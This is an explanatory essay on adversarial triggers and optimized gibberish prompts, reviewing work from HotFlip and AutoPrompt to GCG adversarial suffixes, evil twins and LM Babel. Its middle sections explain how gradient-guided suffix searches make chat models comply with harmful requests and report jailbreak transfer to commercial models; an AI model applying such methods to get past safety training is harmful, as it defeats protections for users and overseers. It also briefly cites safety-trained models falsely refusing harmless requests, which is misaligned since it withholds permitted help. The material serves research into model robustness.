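# What adversarial triggers reveal about what instruction-following training actually learned

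## Nonsense prompts and the question they raise about trained language models

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Companies train the models behind chatbots to follow instructions, so a user who asks which continent Kenya is in normally gets a plain answer. Automatic search can still find strings that look like nonsense to a person but reliably change what such a model does. An *optimized prompt* is a string that search software assembles to produce a chosen behaviour, and people usually cannot read it. An *adversarial trigger* is an optimized prompt that makes a model act against its training or against its user's evident purpose. An *adversarial suffix* is an adversarial trigger placed at the end of a request.

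These strings could support nearly opposite conclusions about what training achieves. A person who understood the question about Kenya would not answer a different one because somebody had typed a few word fragments after it. A model that does so may never have understood the question, and its ordinary good behaviour may rest on statistical patterns without meaning. That inference is natural but skips several steps, and some researchers have used the same sort of string to argue that models know more than their answers to plain questions show.

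### How a model comes to follow instructions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the network. The network takes a sequence of embeddings and computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next.

Pretraining sets most of the network's numbers. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) compares it to autocomplete. The network takes in human-written text, predicts each next word, and is adjusted slightly to make the actual next word more probable. For the Allen Institute for AI's openly documented Olmo 3 models, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, followed by 100 billion tokens of more selective material and a shorter stage on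 long documents. These three stages took about 47 of the 56 days of training for the 32-billion-parameter version.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the later stages of training. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) attribute this behavior to the training data, since internet text contains few instructions followed by answers.

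Instruction tuning supplies those pairs. Developers train the base model further on instructions and good responses. The objective is still next-token prediction, but usually only the response tokens are scored. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 used about 10,000 examples, by Lambert's count, and the open Tülu 3 recipe of 2024 used about a million. The objective has no term for what the user wanted. If the model learns to represent the user's intention at this stage, it does so because that helps it predict the response.

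The model's input here also includes chat-template tokens, fixed markers that the chat software automatically inserts between the user's message and the model's reply to indicate whose turn it is. As Carlini and colleagues point out, a user can type anything inside a message but cannot alter the markers that follow it, so these markers always come between an adversarial suffix and the reply.

Preference training comes next, and it works on whole responses. People compare two answers to the same request, and developers train a reward model to give the preferred answer a higher score. In the standard form, with scores r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Developers then train the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far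 from where it started. Some methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Recent recipes add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

Researchers disagree about how much these later stages teach. *LIMA* proposes the "superficial alignment hypothesis", that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that tuning only selects a format for talking to users. Lambert accepts that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially, but he rejects the word "superficial" because reinforcement learning now changes how models reason as well as how they sound.

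Models learn refusals through the same channels. Developers mix harmful requests, each paired with a polite refusal, into the training data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which making only about 5% of the examples refusals was often enough to produce safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. There are two possible explanations for why so few examples were enough. The base model may already have had something like a concept of harm and only needed to connect it to a response, or it may have picked up a shallow cue. False refusals suggest that models rely at least partly on a shallow cue. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes safety-trained models that reject harmless requests because they superficially resemble harmful ones. A question about how to kill a frozen computer program could trigger this kind of refusal. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond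 Shallow Alignment*, compared three training methods on three models and found that the method changes how the network computes a refusal. No method spread refusals beyond a few fragile components while also preserving general ability and leaving the refusals open to small corrections.

### How a search finds an optimized prompt

The search begins with a target output. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target, so a lower loss means the target is more likely. The search changes the tokens at some positions in the prompt to lower the loss.

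Testing every possible one-token swap is too slow, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 free positions, a single round would take a million runs of the model. The usual shortcut uses the gradient of the loss with respect to a token's embedding, which gives the effect on the loss of slightly changing each number in the embedding. Subtracting the old token's embedding from the new one's, multiplying each number in the difference by the matching number in the gradient, and adding up the products gives an estimate of how much the swap would change the loss. The search shortlists the swaps with the best estimates, runs the model on each, and keeps the one that does best.

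Suppose the text is "Kenya the the", where both copies of "the" are placeholders, and the target for the next token is "Africa". The numbers in this example are invented, and the embeddings have two parts where real ones have thousands. At the second placeholder, the gradient is (−2, 1). Replacing "the" with "continent" changes the embedding by (0.7, 0.2), so the estimated change in the loss is (0.7 × −2) + (0.2 × 1) = −1.2.

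| Token in the second slot | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | Tested probability of "Africa" | Tested loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the (current) | (0.2, 0.1) | 0 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| zebra | (0.8, −0.4) | −1.7 | 0.08 | 2.53 |
| continent | (0.9, 0.3) | −1.2 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| ruary | (0.6, −0.2) | −1.1 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| invoice | (−0.3, 0.5) | +1.4 | not tested | not tested |

The estimate ranks "zebra" first, but the test shows that it barely helps. The gradient predicts the effect of small shifts, and changing a token is a large jump, so the search has to test its shortlist. The token that helps most in the test is "ruary", the end of "February", so the search keeps it and moves on to another swap.

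The loss does not reward readability. The sensible choice, "continent," did fairly well, but a meaningless fragment did slightly better, and many rounds of such small improvements produce gibberish. The gibberish is therefore partly a product of the search, and a readable prompt with much the same effect may exist nearby. The fact that the fragment worked at all still needs an explanation.

With Kenya as the only example, the search could also succeed by finding a token that makes "Africa" more likely after any input. Practical searches average the loss over many examples, here many countries paired with their continents, so that only a string that works across them achieves a low loss.

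### From flipped letters to adversarial suffixes

The gradient shortcut for text goes back to *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which used it in the opposite direction, to raise a classifier's loss on the correct answer. The classifier sorted news stories by topic, reading them letter by letter. In a story about the hundredth birthday of Soweto, changing the last letter of "mood" switched the prediction from world news, at 57% confidence, to science and technology, at 95%. Such changes had little effect on crowd workers sorting the stories, whose median accuracy fell from 87.49% to 85.71%. An exclamation mark in the middle of "past" gave the word an internal representation close to those of "pasturing" and "pastor". In that case, the error arose in the network's encoding of the word, before the network classified the story.

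Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for triggers, strings that mislead a model whatever input they are added to. Placing the words "zoning tapping fiennes" before favourable film reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Because the same trigger works across many inputs, it can expose a general habit of the model, as some of these triggers clearly did.

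The best example comes from a task in which a model must decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or neither. Adding the single word "nobody" to the start of the second sentence made one model label 99.43% of the sentences that did follow as contradictions. In the training data, "nobody" was the word most strongly associated with the contradiction label. To test whether this association explained the errors, Wallace and colleagues took other words strongly associated with contradiction directly from the data, without searching for triggers. These words worked as triggers too. "No" reduced accuracy on sentences that did follow to 2.26%, and "tv" reduced it to 1.45%. Adding "tv" should not have affected a model that compared the two sentences.

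Triggers for question-answering models were similar. The trigger for "why" questions contained "because", the token most typical of the text just before the answer to such questions. A trigger for "where" questions, which planted "new york" in the passage as a false answer, succeeded nearly half the time, and still did when "los angeles" replaced "new york". When the researchers cut each question to just "where?", the trigger succeeded every time. The models were largely selecting a phrase of the right type in the right context. But strings made only of the most typical tokens did little better than planting the false answer alone, so simple word associations explain only part of the effect.

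The trigger for GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model from OpenAI, was a six-token string that led the model to produce racist text after unrelated inputs. Wallace and colleagues call it nonsensical. One token named an ethnic group, but on its own it led to explicit racism in 2% of 100 samples, against 63% for the whole string. "Nobody" and "because" had pointed to patterns in a dataset, but no one could tell from the GPT-2 string why it worked.

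Some triggers also seemed to contain tokens that worked only because of quirks in the model used to find them. Removing any token from a question-answering trigger weakened it on that model, but shortening the "why" trigger raised its success rate on a different model from 49.7% to 72.9% of questions.

A year later, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used the method in *AutoPrompt* for a benign purpose, to find out what pretrained models know. They worried that clumsy questions would hide this knowledge, so they used the shortlist-and-test procedure described above to search for the prompt that best brought out correct answers. To judge whether a film review was favourable, the best prompt for the model RoBERTa was the review followed by "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" and a blank to fill. It scored 91.4%, while the sensible "this movie was" scored 85.2%. On factual questions, the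 model BERT ranked the right answer first 43.3% of the time with optimized prompts and 31.1% with handwritten ones. Shin and colleagues had barred common answers from the optimized prompts, so the search could not raise the score by including them.

Some of these prompts were ungrammatical but on topic. The one for a player's position in a team included "striker", "baseman" and "defensive". Others contained words and symbols with no visible connection to the task. Shin and colleagues read all of them as evidence that a prompt sets a lower bound on the model's knowledge, since the answer has to come from somewhere. Their own data limit this claim. In one experiment the models had to extract a fact from a sentence, and BERT's score fell from 90.73% to 56.43% when the sentences contained altered facts, so much of its success had come from memory rather than reading. Even so, the experiments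 show that a nonsense string can bring out a real competence, so a model's response to nonsense does not by itself show that it lacks understanding.

For a while, models with chat training seemed to resist such searches. Carlini and colleagues found that the better of two existing methods made GPT-2 produce a chosen toxic phrase 84% of the time, but only 8% for Vicuna, a model tuned for chat. They blamed the search methods, which also missed working strings in tests where such strings were certain to exist. They predicted that stronger methods would succeed.

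*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. It made a seemingly minor change to AutoPrompt, which picks a position first and compares swaps only there. GCG compares swaps across all positions and makes the best one. It searches for a suffix that gets the model to open with a compliant reply, on the theory that a model that starts to comply will continue. A suffix found with 25 harmful requests worked for 84% of 100 new ones put to Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 35% for AutoPrompt.

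A trigger's *universality* is how widely it works across requests to one model, and *transfer* is whether it also works on other models. Transfer varied a great deal. One suffix found on small open models worked on 47.4% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 1.8% of requests to Claude 2, both commercial models of that year.

Zou and colleagues asked whether their suffixes meant anything but reached no firm conclusion. One suffix contained a legible phrase that roughly described the reply the search was optimizing for, even though the search had started from an arbitrary string and followed noisy gradients. Others had much less structure. GCG thus produced both kinds of string in a single experiment, whereas Wallace and colleagues had found them in different tasks.

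### Two senses of understanding and four readings of the evidence

A *semantic feature* is a pattern, in a text or in a network's internal activity, that corresponds to something the text means, such as that a review is favourable or that a question asks for a place. A *non-robust feature* is a pattern that predicts the right answer in ordinary data but that a small, targeted change can reverse. The idea comes from research on image classifiers, and Zou and colleagues mention it as a possible reason why triggers transfer. A non-robust feature can be an ordinary word. "Nobody" did predict contradiction in the training data, but adding it to the second sentence changed the verdict whatever the first sentence had been.

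The phrase "understands what the user intends" has two senses, which are often conflated in arguments about triggers. A model may *represent* the intention, meaning that some of its internal activity differs depending on whether the user wants to know Kenya's continent or its capital. Or the intention may *govern* the model's behaviour, meaning that what the user wants determines what the model does across a wide range of wordings and distractions. An intention can govern behaviour to a greater or lesser degree, but only if the model represents it.

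In a survey written in early 2023, Bowman collects evidence that models form representations of the world behind the text. For example, a network trained only on lists of board-game moves develops an internal record of the board, and language models can infer what the author of a document believes. He considered these representations weak and sporadic at the time. He also writes that no training technique can guarantee appropriate behaviour, or even make a model *try* to behave appropriately as far as its skills and knowledge allow. If both claims hold, a model can represent an intention and still not act on it.

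Suppose a suffix makes a model answer "Nairobi" when asked which continent Kenya is in. The model may no longer represent the question correctly, or it may represent the question correctly but answer a different one. Either failure could produce the same output, so the answer alone cannot show which one occurred.

At least four readings are possible. The bleakest is that the model understands nothing and that instruction tuning attached responses to surface cues, which a trigger supplies. "Nobody" and the false refusals fit this reading well. If it is right in general, researchers should find no stable representation of what a user wants, and any they do find should fail when the wording changes.

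Another possibility is that the string carries meaning that only models can interpret. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) defends a version of this view, arguing that noisy strings can contain latent features that many models can use. The on-topic tokens in AutoPrompt's prompts give the view some support. If it is correct, a string should keep its content when used on a new task or model.

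The string may instead exploit a chance arrangement of one network's weights that another training run would not have produced. The trimmed "why" trigger supports this explanation. The widespread transfer of GCG suffixes between models counts against it, though models trained on one another's outputs may share the same accidents. Vicuna, one of the models used in the search, was trained on ChatGPT's responses, and Zou and colleagues suspect that this helped their suffixes work against GPT-3.5.

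Finally, the model may understand the request, in that it represents it correctly, while something else controls its response. A refusal could depend on one narrow internal signal, a *refusal direction*, that a suffix can suppress without affecting the rest. Researchers can test this with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal activations. If the probe still finds the original request correctly represented when the suffix takes effect, the failure lies in what controls the behaviour. More than one of these readings can be true, since a word like "nobody" and a GCG suffix may well need different explanations.

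## Tests of whether nonsense prompts carry meaning for a model

If a nonsense string carries the content of an ordinary request, a model should respond to both in much the same way, and changing part of the string should change the matching part of the response. Researchers have tested both predictions with harmless questions about topics such as soil, stars and invented companies. Refusal training does not affect these tasks, so they show more clearly what the string itself contributes.

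### Evil twins of ordinary prompts

In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) searched for unreadable strings that have the same effect as ordinary prompts, which they call evil twins. A search for an adversarial suffix usually targets one opening phrase, but an evil twin should make each of the many answers a model could give about as likely as the original prompt does.

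The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far a twin falls short of this. Call the original prompt p*, the candidate twin p, and a response d. Then:

KL(p* ‖ p) = the average of [log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p)] over the responses d that the model gives to p*

The divergence is zero only if each response is as likely under one prompt as under the other. Suppose a model answers a prompt "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time. If it gives each answer half the time under a candidate prompt, the divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. If it answers "yes" 75% of the time and "no" 25% of the time, the divergence is about 0.007.

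A prompt has too many possible responses to list, so Melamed and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each original prompt. Because the first term in the formula does not depend on the candidate string, the search can drop it and look for the string that gives the 100 samples the highest total log-probability. GCG swaps tokens in the usual way, with the 100 whole responses as its target.

For comparison, GPT-4 read the same 100 responses and guessed what prompt had produced them. For "Name two ways to aerate soil", it guessed "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which had a divergence of 19.4 on the chat model Vicuna. The search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", with a divergence of 3.7. This string is garbled, but it contains "aerate soil", "ways" and the number that GPT-4's guess left out, since "két" is Hungarian for "two".

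Another pair shows a limit of the measure. For "Describe the star formation process", GPT-4 guessed "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which most readers would accept as nearly the same request. Its divergence from the original was 16.3, compared with 4.4 for a string ending in "cation of stars efect". Differences in log-probability add up over every token of a response, so a paraphrase can score badly if it makes the model open its answers differently, even though it asks for the same information. A low divergence means that two prompts have similar effects in detail, not that they have similar meanings. Even the string was far from a perfect match, since a divergence of 4.4 means that a typical response to the original prompt was about 80 times less probable after the string.

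The search's results depend heavily on where it starts. It beat GPT-4's guess on 54% of 100 prompts when it started from arbitrary tokens, and on 92% when it started from that guess. The best twins therefore began as readable English that the search then garbled, and some of their on-topic words may be left over from the start. Melamed and colleagues tried these same twins on other models. As judge, GPT-4 gave top marks to 71 of 100 responses from Vicuna, 75 from Gemini Pro, 62 from GPT-4 itself and 36 from Claude 3 Haiku. Leftover English could explain much of this success, since all of these models can process words like "aerate soil".

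### Gibberish that produces a chosen sentence

In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) chose ordinary sentences and searched for gibberish prompts that would make a model write them word for word. They call these prompts LM Babel. Their harmless targets were 200 opening sentences from Wikipedia articles, 200 news headlines and 200 first lines of company emails. Each search began with a row of exclamation marks, so any meaningful word in the finished 20-token prompt came from the search itself.

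The 7-billion-parameter version of Vicuna reproduced 66% of the Wikipedia sentences exactly, 40% of the headlines and 35% of the email lines. The figures for Llama 2 of the same size were 40%, 29% and 20%. Short targets were much easier to produce than long ones. When the target was a random string of tokens, the search succeeded less than 3% of the time. Babel prompts seem to steer a model towards text to which it already assigns a high probability, rather than towards arbitrary text.

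One failure is more informative than most of the successes. The target was a sentence about *Moskva*, "the second and final studio album by Russian pop group Glukoza". The gibberish contained "Mosk", "Russian", "Studio", "finishing" and "zweiten" (German for "second"). Vicuna wrote that *Moskva* was the second and final studio album by the Russian post-hardcore band Glintshake, and added a release date and two singles. The string conveyed nearly everything except the group's name and style, and the model filled the gap with something plausible. We would not expect this kind of partial failure if the string worked like a password.

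On average, about two of the 20 tokens in a Babel prompt also appeared in its target sentence, and prompts with more shared tokens were not significantly more successful. Other tokens indicated the kind of text. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki" or "Wikipedia", although those words never appeared in the targets, and some prompts for headlines contained "news" or "title". The models had very probably seen such labels beside such text in pretraining, which makes "wiki" a fairly sensible way to ask for an encyclopedia sentence.

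Cherepanova and Zou also looked for structure in the strings as a whole. Llama 2 predicted Babel prompts about as poorly as random tokens, with average perplexity scores of 11.73 and 11.56, against 4.10 for natural prompts. They also measured conditional entropy, which is how uncertain the next token remains once the previous one is known, so text with regular word pairs scores lower. Babel prompts scored 13.08, about a fifth of the way from random strings (13.35) to natural prompts (12.06). The gap between Babel prompts and random strings is small but well outside the sampling error, which was about 0.003 for both. Frequent reuse of tokens such as "wiki" would also lower the entropy, so the gap need not reflect anything like grammar.

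Removing or replacing a single token made more than 70% of the working prompts fail, and removing the punctuation from those found on Llama 2 made 97% fail. A person can usually still follow a request with one word missing. The failure rates are partly due to a strict test, which counts one changed word in the output as a failure, but they are hard to explain if "Mosk", "Russian" and "Studio" alone produce the output.

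### Reading facts from a scrambled text

A stronger test uses a string for something other than what it was searched for. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* reports such a test, in addition to training models on nonsense instructions. The researchers took a short text and searched for a garbled version from which two models, Mistral and Vicuna, could best reconstruct the original. They then gave the garbled version to these two models and five others and asked ordinary questions about it.

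One set of texts stated invented facts, such as a company called EcoGardens launching a sustainable packaging initiative. No model could have learned these facts in pretraining, so the answers had to come from the string. The other set contained easy arithmetic problems. The control was the original text with its words shuffled and some exclamation marks inserted.

| Version of the text | Invented facts, two search models | Invented facts, five other models | Arithmetic, two search models | Arithmetic, five other models |
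|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled words | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Optimized string | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Natural text | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.88 |

The search did not use the five other models or optimize the strings for answering questions, yet these models correctly answered 80% of the questions about invented facts and 54% of the arithmetic problems. This rules out the idea that the strings only exploit accidents in the weights of Mistral and Vicuna.

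The strings don't necessarily belong to a language of their own, because the search started from the shuffled words used as the control and kept many of them. One problem reads, "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms." The garbled version begins "Each and : algebra dinner! absolutely 7" and goes on to include "seastar collected", "5", "14", "starfish with", "Carly" and "arms". It keeps all the numbers and nearly all the other words. When the researchers started without the original words and barred the search from using them, performance was "significantly sub-optimal". They concede that their strings are not completely unnatural.

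In the shuffled control, which kept the original words but not their order, models still answered 54% of the questions about invented facts. A question such as "What recent initiative did EcoGardens launch?" supplies half of the sentence, so the model only has to find the other half among the shuffled words. Measurements inside the network fit this explanation. As the model read the relevant words of the question, its internal representation of the garbled text moved sharply towards that of the natural text.

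The search still raised scores by 26 points on the facts and 27 on the arithmetic, where a model must also work out which number belongs to which animal. It most likely did this by restoring clues to the original order, since its objective was to make the original recoverable. When asked to translate the strings back into plain language, models recovered the exact original for 56% of the facts and 66% of the arithmetic problems.

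The study also compares its optimized strings with arithmetic problems cut down to their most influential tokens. The shortened problems did much worse. On the largest Llama model, the best of them scored 0.28, against 0.75 for the optimized strings. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the printed example of the mildest cut, which keeps 70% of the tokens, omits the number 14, and no reader could solve the problem without it.

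These experiments support a modest version of the view that nonsense can carry meaning. Models are good at reading badly damaged English, and English garbled by a search can be easier for them to reconstruct than English shuffled at random. This skill does not come from chat training, since two base models solved 38% and 42% of the garbled arithmetic problems after being shown eight worked examples in plain English.

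### Which tokens do the work

In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) measured how much each token in a nonsense prompt influences the model's responses. A token's influence score is the KL divergence between the full prompt and the prompt without that token, so a score of zero means that removing the token does not change the responses. They scored evil twins found on 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters. They also scored evil twins found on a small model that they trained on children's stories, using whole words as tokens to make its strings easier to interpret.

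In most prompts, one token mattered far more than the rest. The first two rows of the table come from the story model and the last two from Pythia-1.4B, an openly documented base model.

| Prompt | Most influential token | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." | full stop, 14.80 | "Tom", 7.65 | "played", 2.13 |
| Its twin, "Bee Squeak Dickie paw … glanced dancers." | full stop, 16.23 | "Bee", 2.75 | "dancers", 0.74 |
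| "Construct a web address for a book recommendation website." | full stop, 4.00 | "Construct", 2.04 | "book", 1.74 |
| Its twin, "onas books auored A gateway URL:** … OKnote?)." | "?).", 3.68 | "URL", 2.65 | ":**", 0.77 |

Punctuation was the most common type of top-ranked token in base models, and nouns were the most common elsewhere. Punctuation matters because these models predict what comes next from the last position in the prompt. A full stop there leads the model to begin a new sentence, whereas without one it must continue the old sentence, which changes the whole response. The table shows the same for ordinary prompts.

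The two twins in the table differ in how much sense they make. "URL" and "books" clearly belong to a request for the web address of a site that recommends books. The twin from the story model contains the familiar name "Tom", but removing "Bee" or "dancers" had more effect than removing "Tom", so a reader who assumed the name mattered most would have been wrong.

Nonsense prompts also use unusual vocabulary. In ordinary text, a few words are very common and most are rare. Melamed and colleagues measured how evenly token use was spread over the vocabulary in the prompts, on a scale where 1 means that every token is equally common. The twins scored 0.90 on the story model and 0.93 on Pythia, against 0.71 and 0.80 for the original prompts. They also used more tokens that were rare in the training data. The researchers suggest that models have learned too little about rare tokens, which may leave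 these tokens with unusually strong effects that the search can find. They did not test this explanation, but it would explain some of the prompts' strangeness without assuming that the strange tokens carry meaning.

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) went further in *Evil twins are not that evil* by deleting and replacing tokens in nonsense prompts. To find these prompts, they had a model continue fragments of Wikipedia articles, then searched for a ten-token string that produced exactly the same continuation as each fragment. Their main analysis covers 208 such strings for Pythia-6.9B.

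In 73.2% of the strings, the researchers could delete at least one token without changing the output, and these strings lost 2.6 of their ten tokens on average. The search has to fill a fixed number of slots, so it is bound to include some tokens that do nothing. These tokens account for much of the strings' strange appearance. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and foreign characters made up 46.6% of the deleted tokens and only 24.1% of those that remained.

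Rakotonirina and colleagues distinguish fillers from keywords among the remaining tokens. A filler can't be removed, but many unrelated tokens would work equally well in its place. A keyword has few substitutes, and they are usually related to it, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" or "Iran" for "Tehran". The researchers tried each of 10,000 common tokens in every position, and about three quarters of the positions had at least one substitute that left the output unchanged. The average number of substitutes was about 300 but the median was 15, so a minority of very flexible fillers accounts for most of them.

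The researchers could hardly ever delete or replace the final token, which was often the most readable part of the string. One jumble about antibodies ended in "they", and the model continued, "attack the body's own tissues." Most neighbouring tokens inside the strings never occur side by side in Pythia's training data, but the last token of the string and the first token of the continuation occurred together about as often as neighbouring words in natural text do. The search had found an ordinary transition into the target sentence and had put the topic words somewhere before it.

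The order of the tokens in a nonsense prompt matters, and not only because it determines which token comes last. When Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled the tokens but kept the last one in place, the new output still had almost nothing in common with the old one. They suspect that the strings contain short sequences that have to stay together. When a pair of neighbouring tokens also appeared together in the training data, in either order, the string used the more common order 60.5% of the time, which is only a mild preference. The effect of shuffling also varies between models. In the original evil-twins study, shuffling disturbed natural prompts more than their nonsense twins on every Pythia model, but on Mistral it usually disturbed the twins more.

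The studies' results do not fully agree on how many tokens matter. In the original study, Melamed and colleagues expected to find a few relevant words surrounded by tokens that could be ignored. They replaced each of the first six tokens in turn with a special "unknown" token, which usually did more damage to twins than to natural prompts. The results on deletion and fillers seem to contradict this, but they come from different tests. The "unknown" token is an odd thing to put in a prompt, and substituting it for a filler may do damage even when hundreds of ordinary tokens would not. Testing many different replacements gives a better idea of which tokens work in a given position.

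Natural text also contained many dispensable tokens. Rakotonirina and colleagues applied the same deletion procedure to the original Wikipedia fragments and could remove 61% of the tokens without changing the model's continuation. What was left often looked like a telegram or an unstructured list, and it too contained keywords, fillers and a crucial last token. These similarities are the best reason to think that nonsense prompts exploit the way models process ordinary text. The result also means that models often use only part of a well-formed sentence.

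### Whether nonsense takes a separate route through the network

A year earlier, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion in *Unnatural language processing*. They tested two small base models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, on factual questions. To ask which continent a place is on, a person might write "belongs to the continent of" after its name. The AutoPrompt search found "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough", which worked better. Across all tasks, the larger model answered correctly 46.1% of the time with optimized prompts and 28.8% of the time with human-written ones.

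Kervadec and colleagues recorded which internal units became active while the models read each prompt. The overlap in active units scored between 33 and 66 out of 100 for two prompts of the same type, and between 13 and 26 for prompts of different types. The comparison included a third type of prompt, made of numerical vectors that correspond to no token. The researchers inferred from these results that the models had accidentally developed a distinct pathway for unnatural language.

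They then looked at what the units typical of each prompt type respond to. Units typical of human prompts responded to words such as "why", "noticed" and "really". In the smaller model, units typical of AutoPrompt strings responded to programming terms such as "iterator" and "filename". The researchers suggest that only natural prompts use a truly linguistic circuit. This part of the evidence is limited, because only four units in each model met their criteria for being typical of AutoPrompt strings. In the larger model, those units also responded to many ordinary words, and the overlap between types of prompt tended to be higher. Kervadec and colleagues say they do not know how the units contribute to the right answer.

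Nonsense prompts contain rarer tokens than natural ones, so some units will respond differently even if the model computes the answer the same way in both cases. A difference in activity therefore doesn't establish a difference in mechanism. To test for one, a researcher has to disrupt the network and check which behaviors fail.

In their 2025 study, Melamed and colleagues first trained probes to tell evil twins from the original prompts using the network's activity at the last token. The probes were highly accurate even with only a few features, but close to chance at separating two sets of natural prompts. This agrees with Kervadec and colleagues that the two kinds of prompt look different inside the network.

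Then the researchers set to zero the features that best distinguished the nonsense twins from the natural prompts. They expected this to damage the twins more, and if nonsense used its own pathway, the difference should have been large. They measured damage by how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. Removing these features did more damage than removing random ones, but in most layers it damaged both kinds of prompt about equally. The exceptions were mainly in the first and last layers of some models.

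The intervention is strong evidence against a pathway reserved for gibberish, but it does not prove that both kinds of prompt use the same pathway. The features that differ most between the two could be ones the whole network needs, in which case removing them would hurt performance on everything. The studies used different models and tasks, so their results do not directly contradict each other. The safest reading is that a model detects that a string is strange but still processes it with much of the machinery it uses for ordinary text. In the instruction-tuned models, predictions read from the early layers were similar for a prompt and its twin. They diverged in the middle layers and converged again only in the last few.

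### Irrelevant prompts as a control

In all of these experiments, the model may get some answers right for reasons other than the string. A study of prompts unrelated to the task shows why. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write readable instructions on unrelated themes, such as a secret ritual or a night watch. A filter rejected any candidate with vocabulary from the task, so prompts for mathematics problems, for example, could not mention numbers, equations or calculation.

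The researchers chose these irrelevant prompts by performance rather than at random. They scored 24 candidates on training questions, kept the best five, generated variations on them, and repeated the process. They then tested the best prompt on new questions. Each prompt also kept useful instructions to answer the user's question directly and to give the final answer in a specified format.

On the largest model, Qwen3.5-27B, the winning irrelevant prompts averaged 73.2% over seven sets of questions, compared with 60.1% for the best general-purpose prompt, which told the model to break a problem into steps, and 68.0% for a method that optimizes prompts for each task. On the three smaller models, the irrelevant prompts came close to the best alternative but did not beat it.

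The researchers then replaced most of each prompt with gibberish, keeping a little English for the basic instructions and the answer format. On a set of difficult science questions, the largest model answered 55.2% correctly with gibberish prompts and 54.4% with readable but irrelevant ones. So a nearly meaningless prompt can work as well as a meaningful one for getting right answers. This doesn't show that the gibberish contained any science, because the question was in plain English and the model already had whatever knowledge it used.

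Format probably explains part of the effect. When the researchers used prompts developed for medical multiple-choice questions on school mathematics, accuracy fell to 14% on one model and to between 0% and 2% on two others. The prompts asked for the letter of an option, while the problems had numerical answers, so the models were evidently following the format rule even when the text around it made no sense. But in an analysis of story-based puzzles on the smallest model, a prompt with only the format rule scored close to chance, and adding a role and a tone of voice improved the score substantially.

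Gibberish worked less well than readable prompts in another test, where the researchers searched for prompts that would make a model always choose the first option. Readable prompts made the largest model choose it 99.7% of the time, compared with 56.7% for gibberish, and gibberish was also weaker on the other three models. The readable prompts were about unrelated subjects, but the model that wrote them had been told to hint at the idea of coming first, with phrases such as "the initial path is the only path". That meaning helped push models towards the first option.

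### What matching outputs can show

A correct output is stronger evidence that a string carries meaning when the information is less likely to have come from elsewhere. With the irrelevant prompts, the question supplied the content, and the prompt may have done little more than put the model in a good state to answer. AutoPrompt strings have to convey which fact the question is about, but the fact itself is in the model's weights. When Kervadec and colleagues ran the search on untrained copies of OPT-1.3b, the resulting strings scored 0% in nearly every case, so these prompts depend on something the model learned in training. The experiment with invented facts gives the strongest evidence because the string was the only possible source, but the search in that experiment began with the words of the answer.

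A matching output does not show that two prompts mean the same thing, even when both are in plain English. *BAYESPROMPT* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) mentions in passing that its model answered "Sebastian Vettel" both to a question about the winner of the 2018 French Grand Prix and to one about the youngest Formula 1 world champion. Someone who saw only the answer could not tell which of these questions, or countless others, had produced it.

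Nando Tezoh and colleagues argue that optimized prompts turn out as gibberish because the usual loss, −log P(a | q) for an answer a and a prompt q, is low for far more strings than anyone would ever write, and almost all of them are unreadable. They add a second term, −log P(q), which penalizes prompts that are improbable under the model. They then sample prompts in proportion to their joint probability with the answer, starting from a readable guess. On 371 questions and answers with a small Llama model, this produced much more fluent prompts but slightly lowered the model's confidence in the answers. For the answer "Roger Federer", it produced "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page", which is readable but is not the original question about Wimbledon titles.

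So the existence of a nonsense prompt shows only that the model's responses could have come from nonsense. It does not show that the model prefers nonsense or fails to distinguish it from sense. The evil twins are better evidence than a single matching answer, because 100 whole responses are much less likely to match by coincidence than one name. But even an evil twin can match the outputs more closely than a good paraphrase does, as the question about new stars showed.

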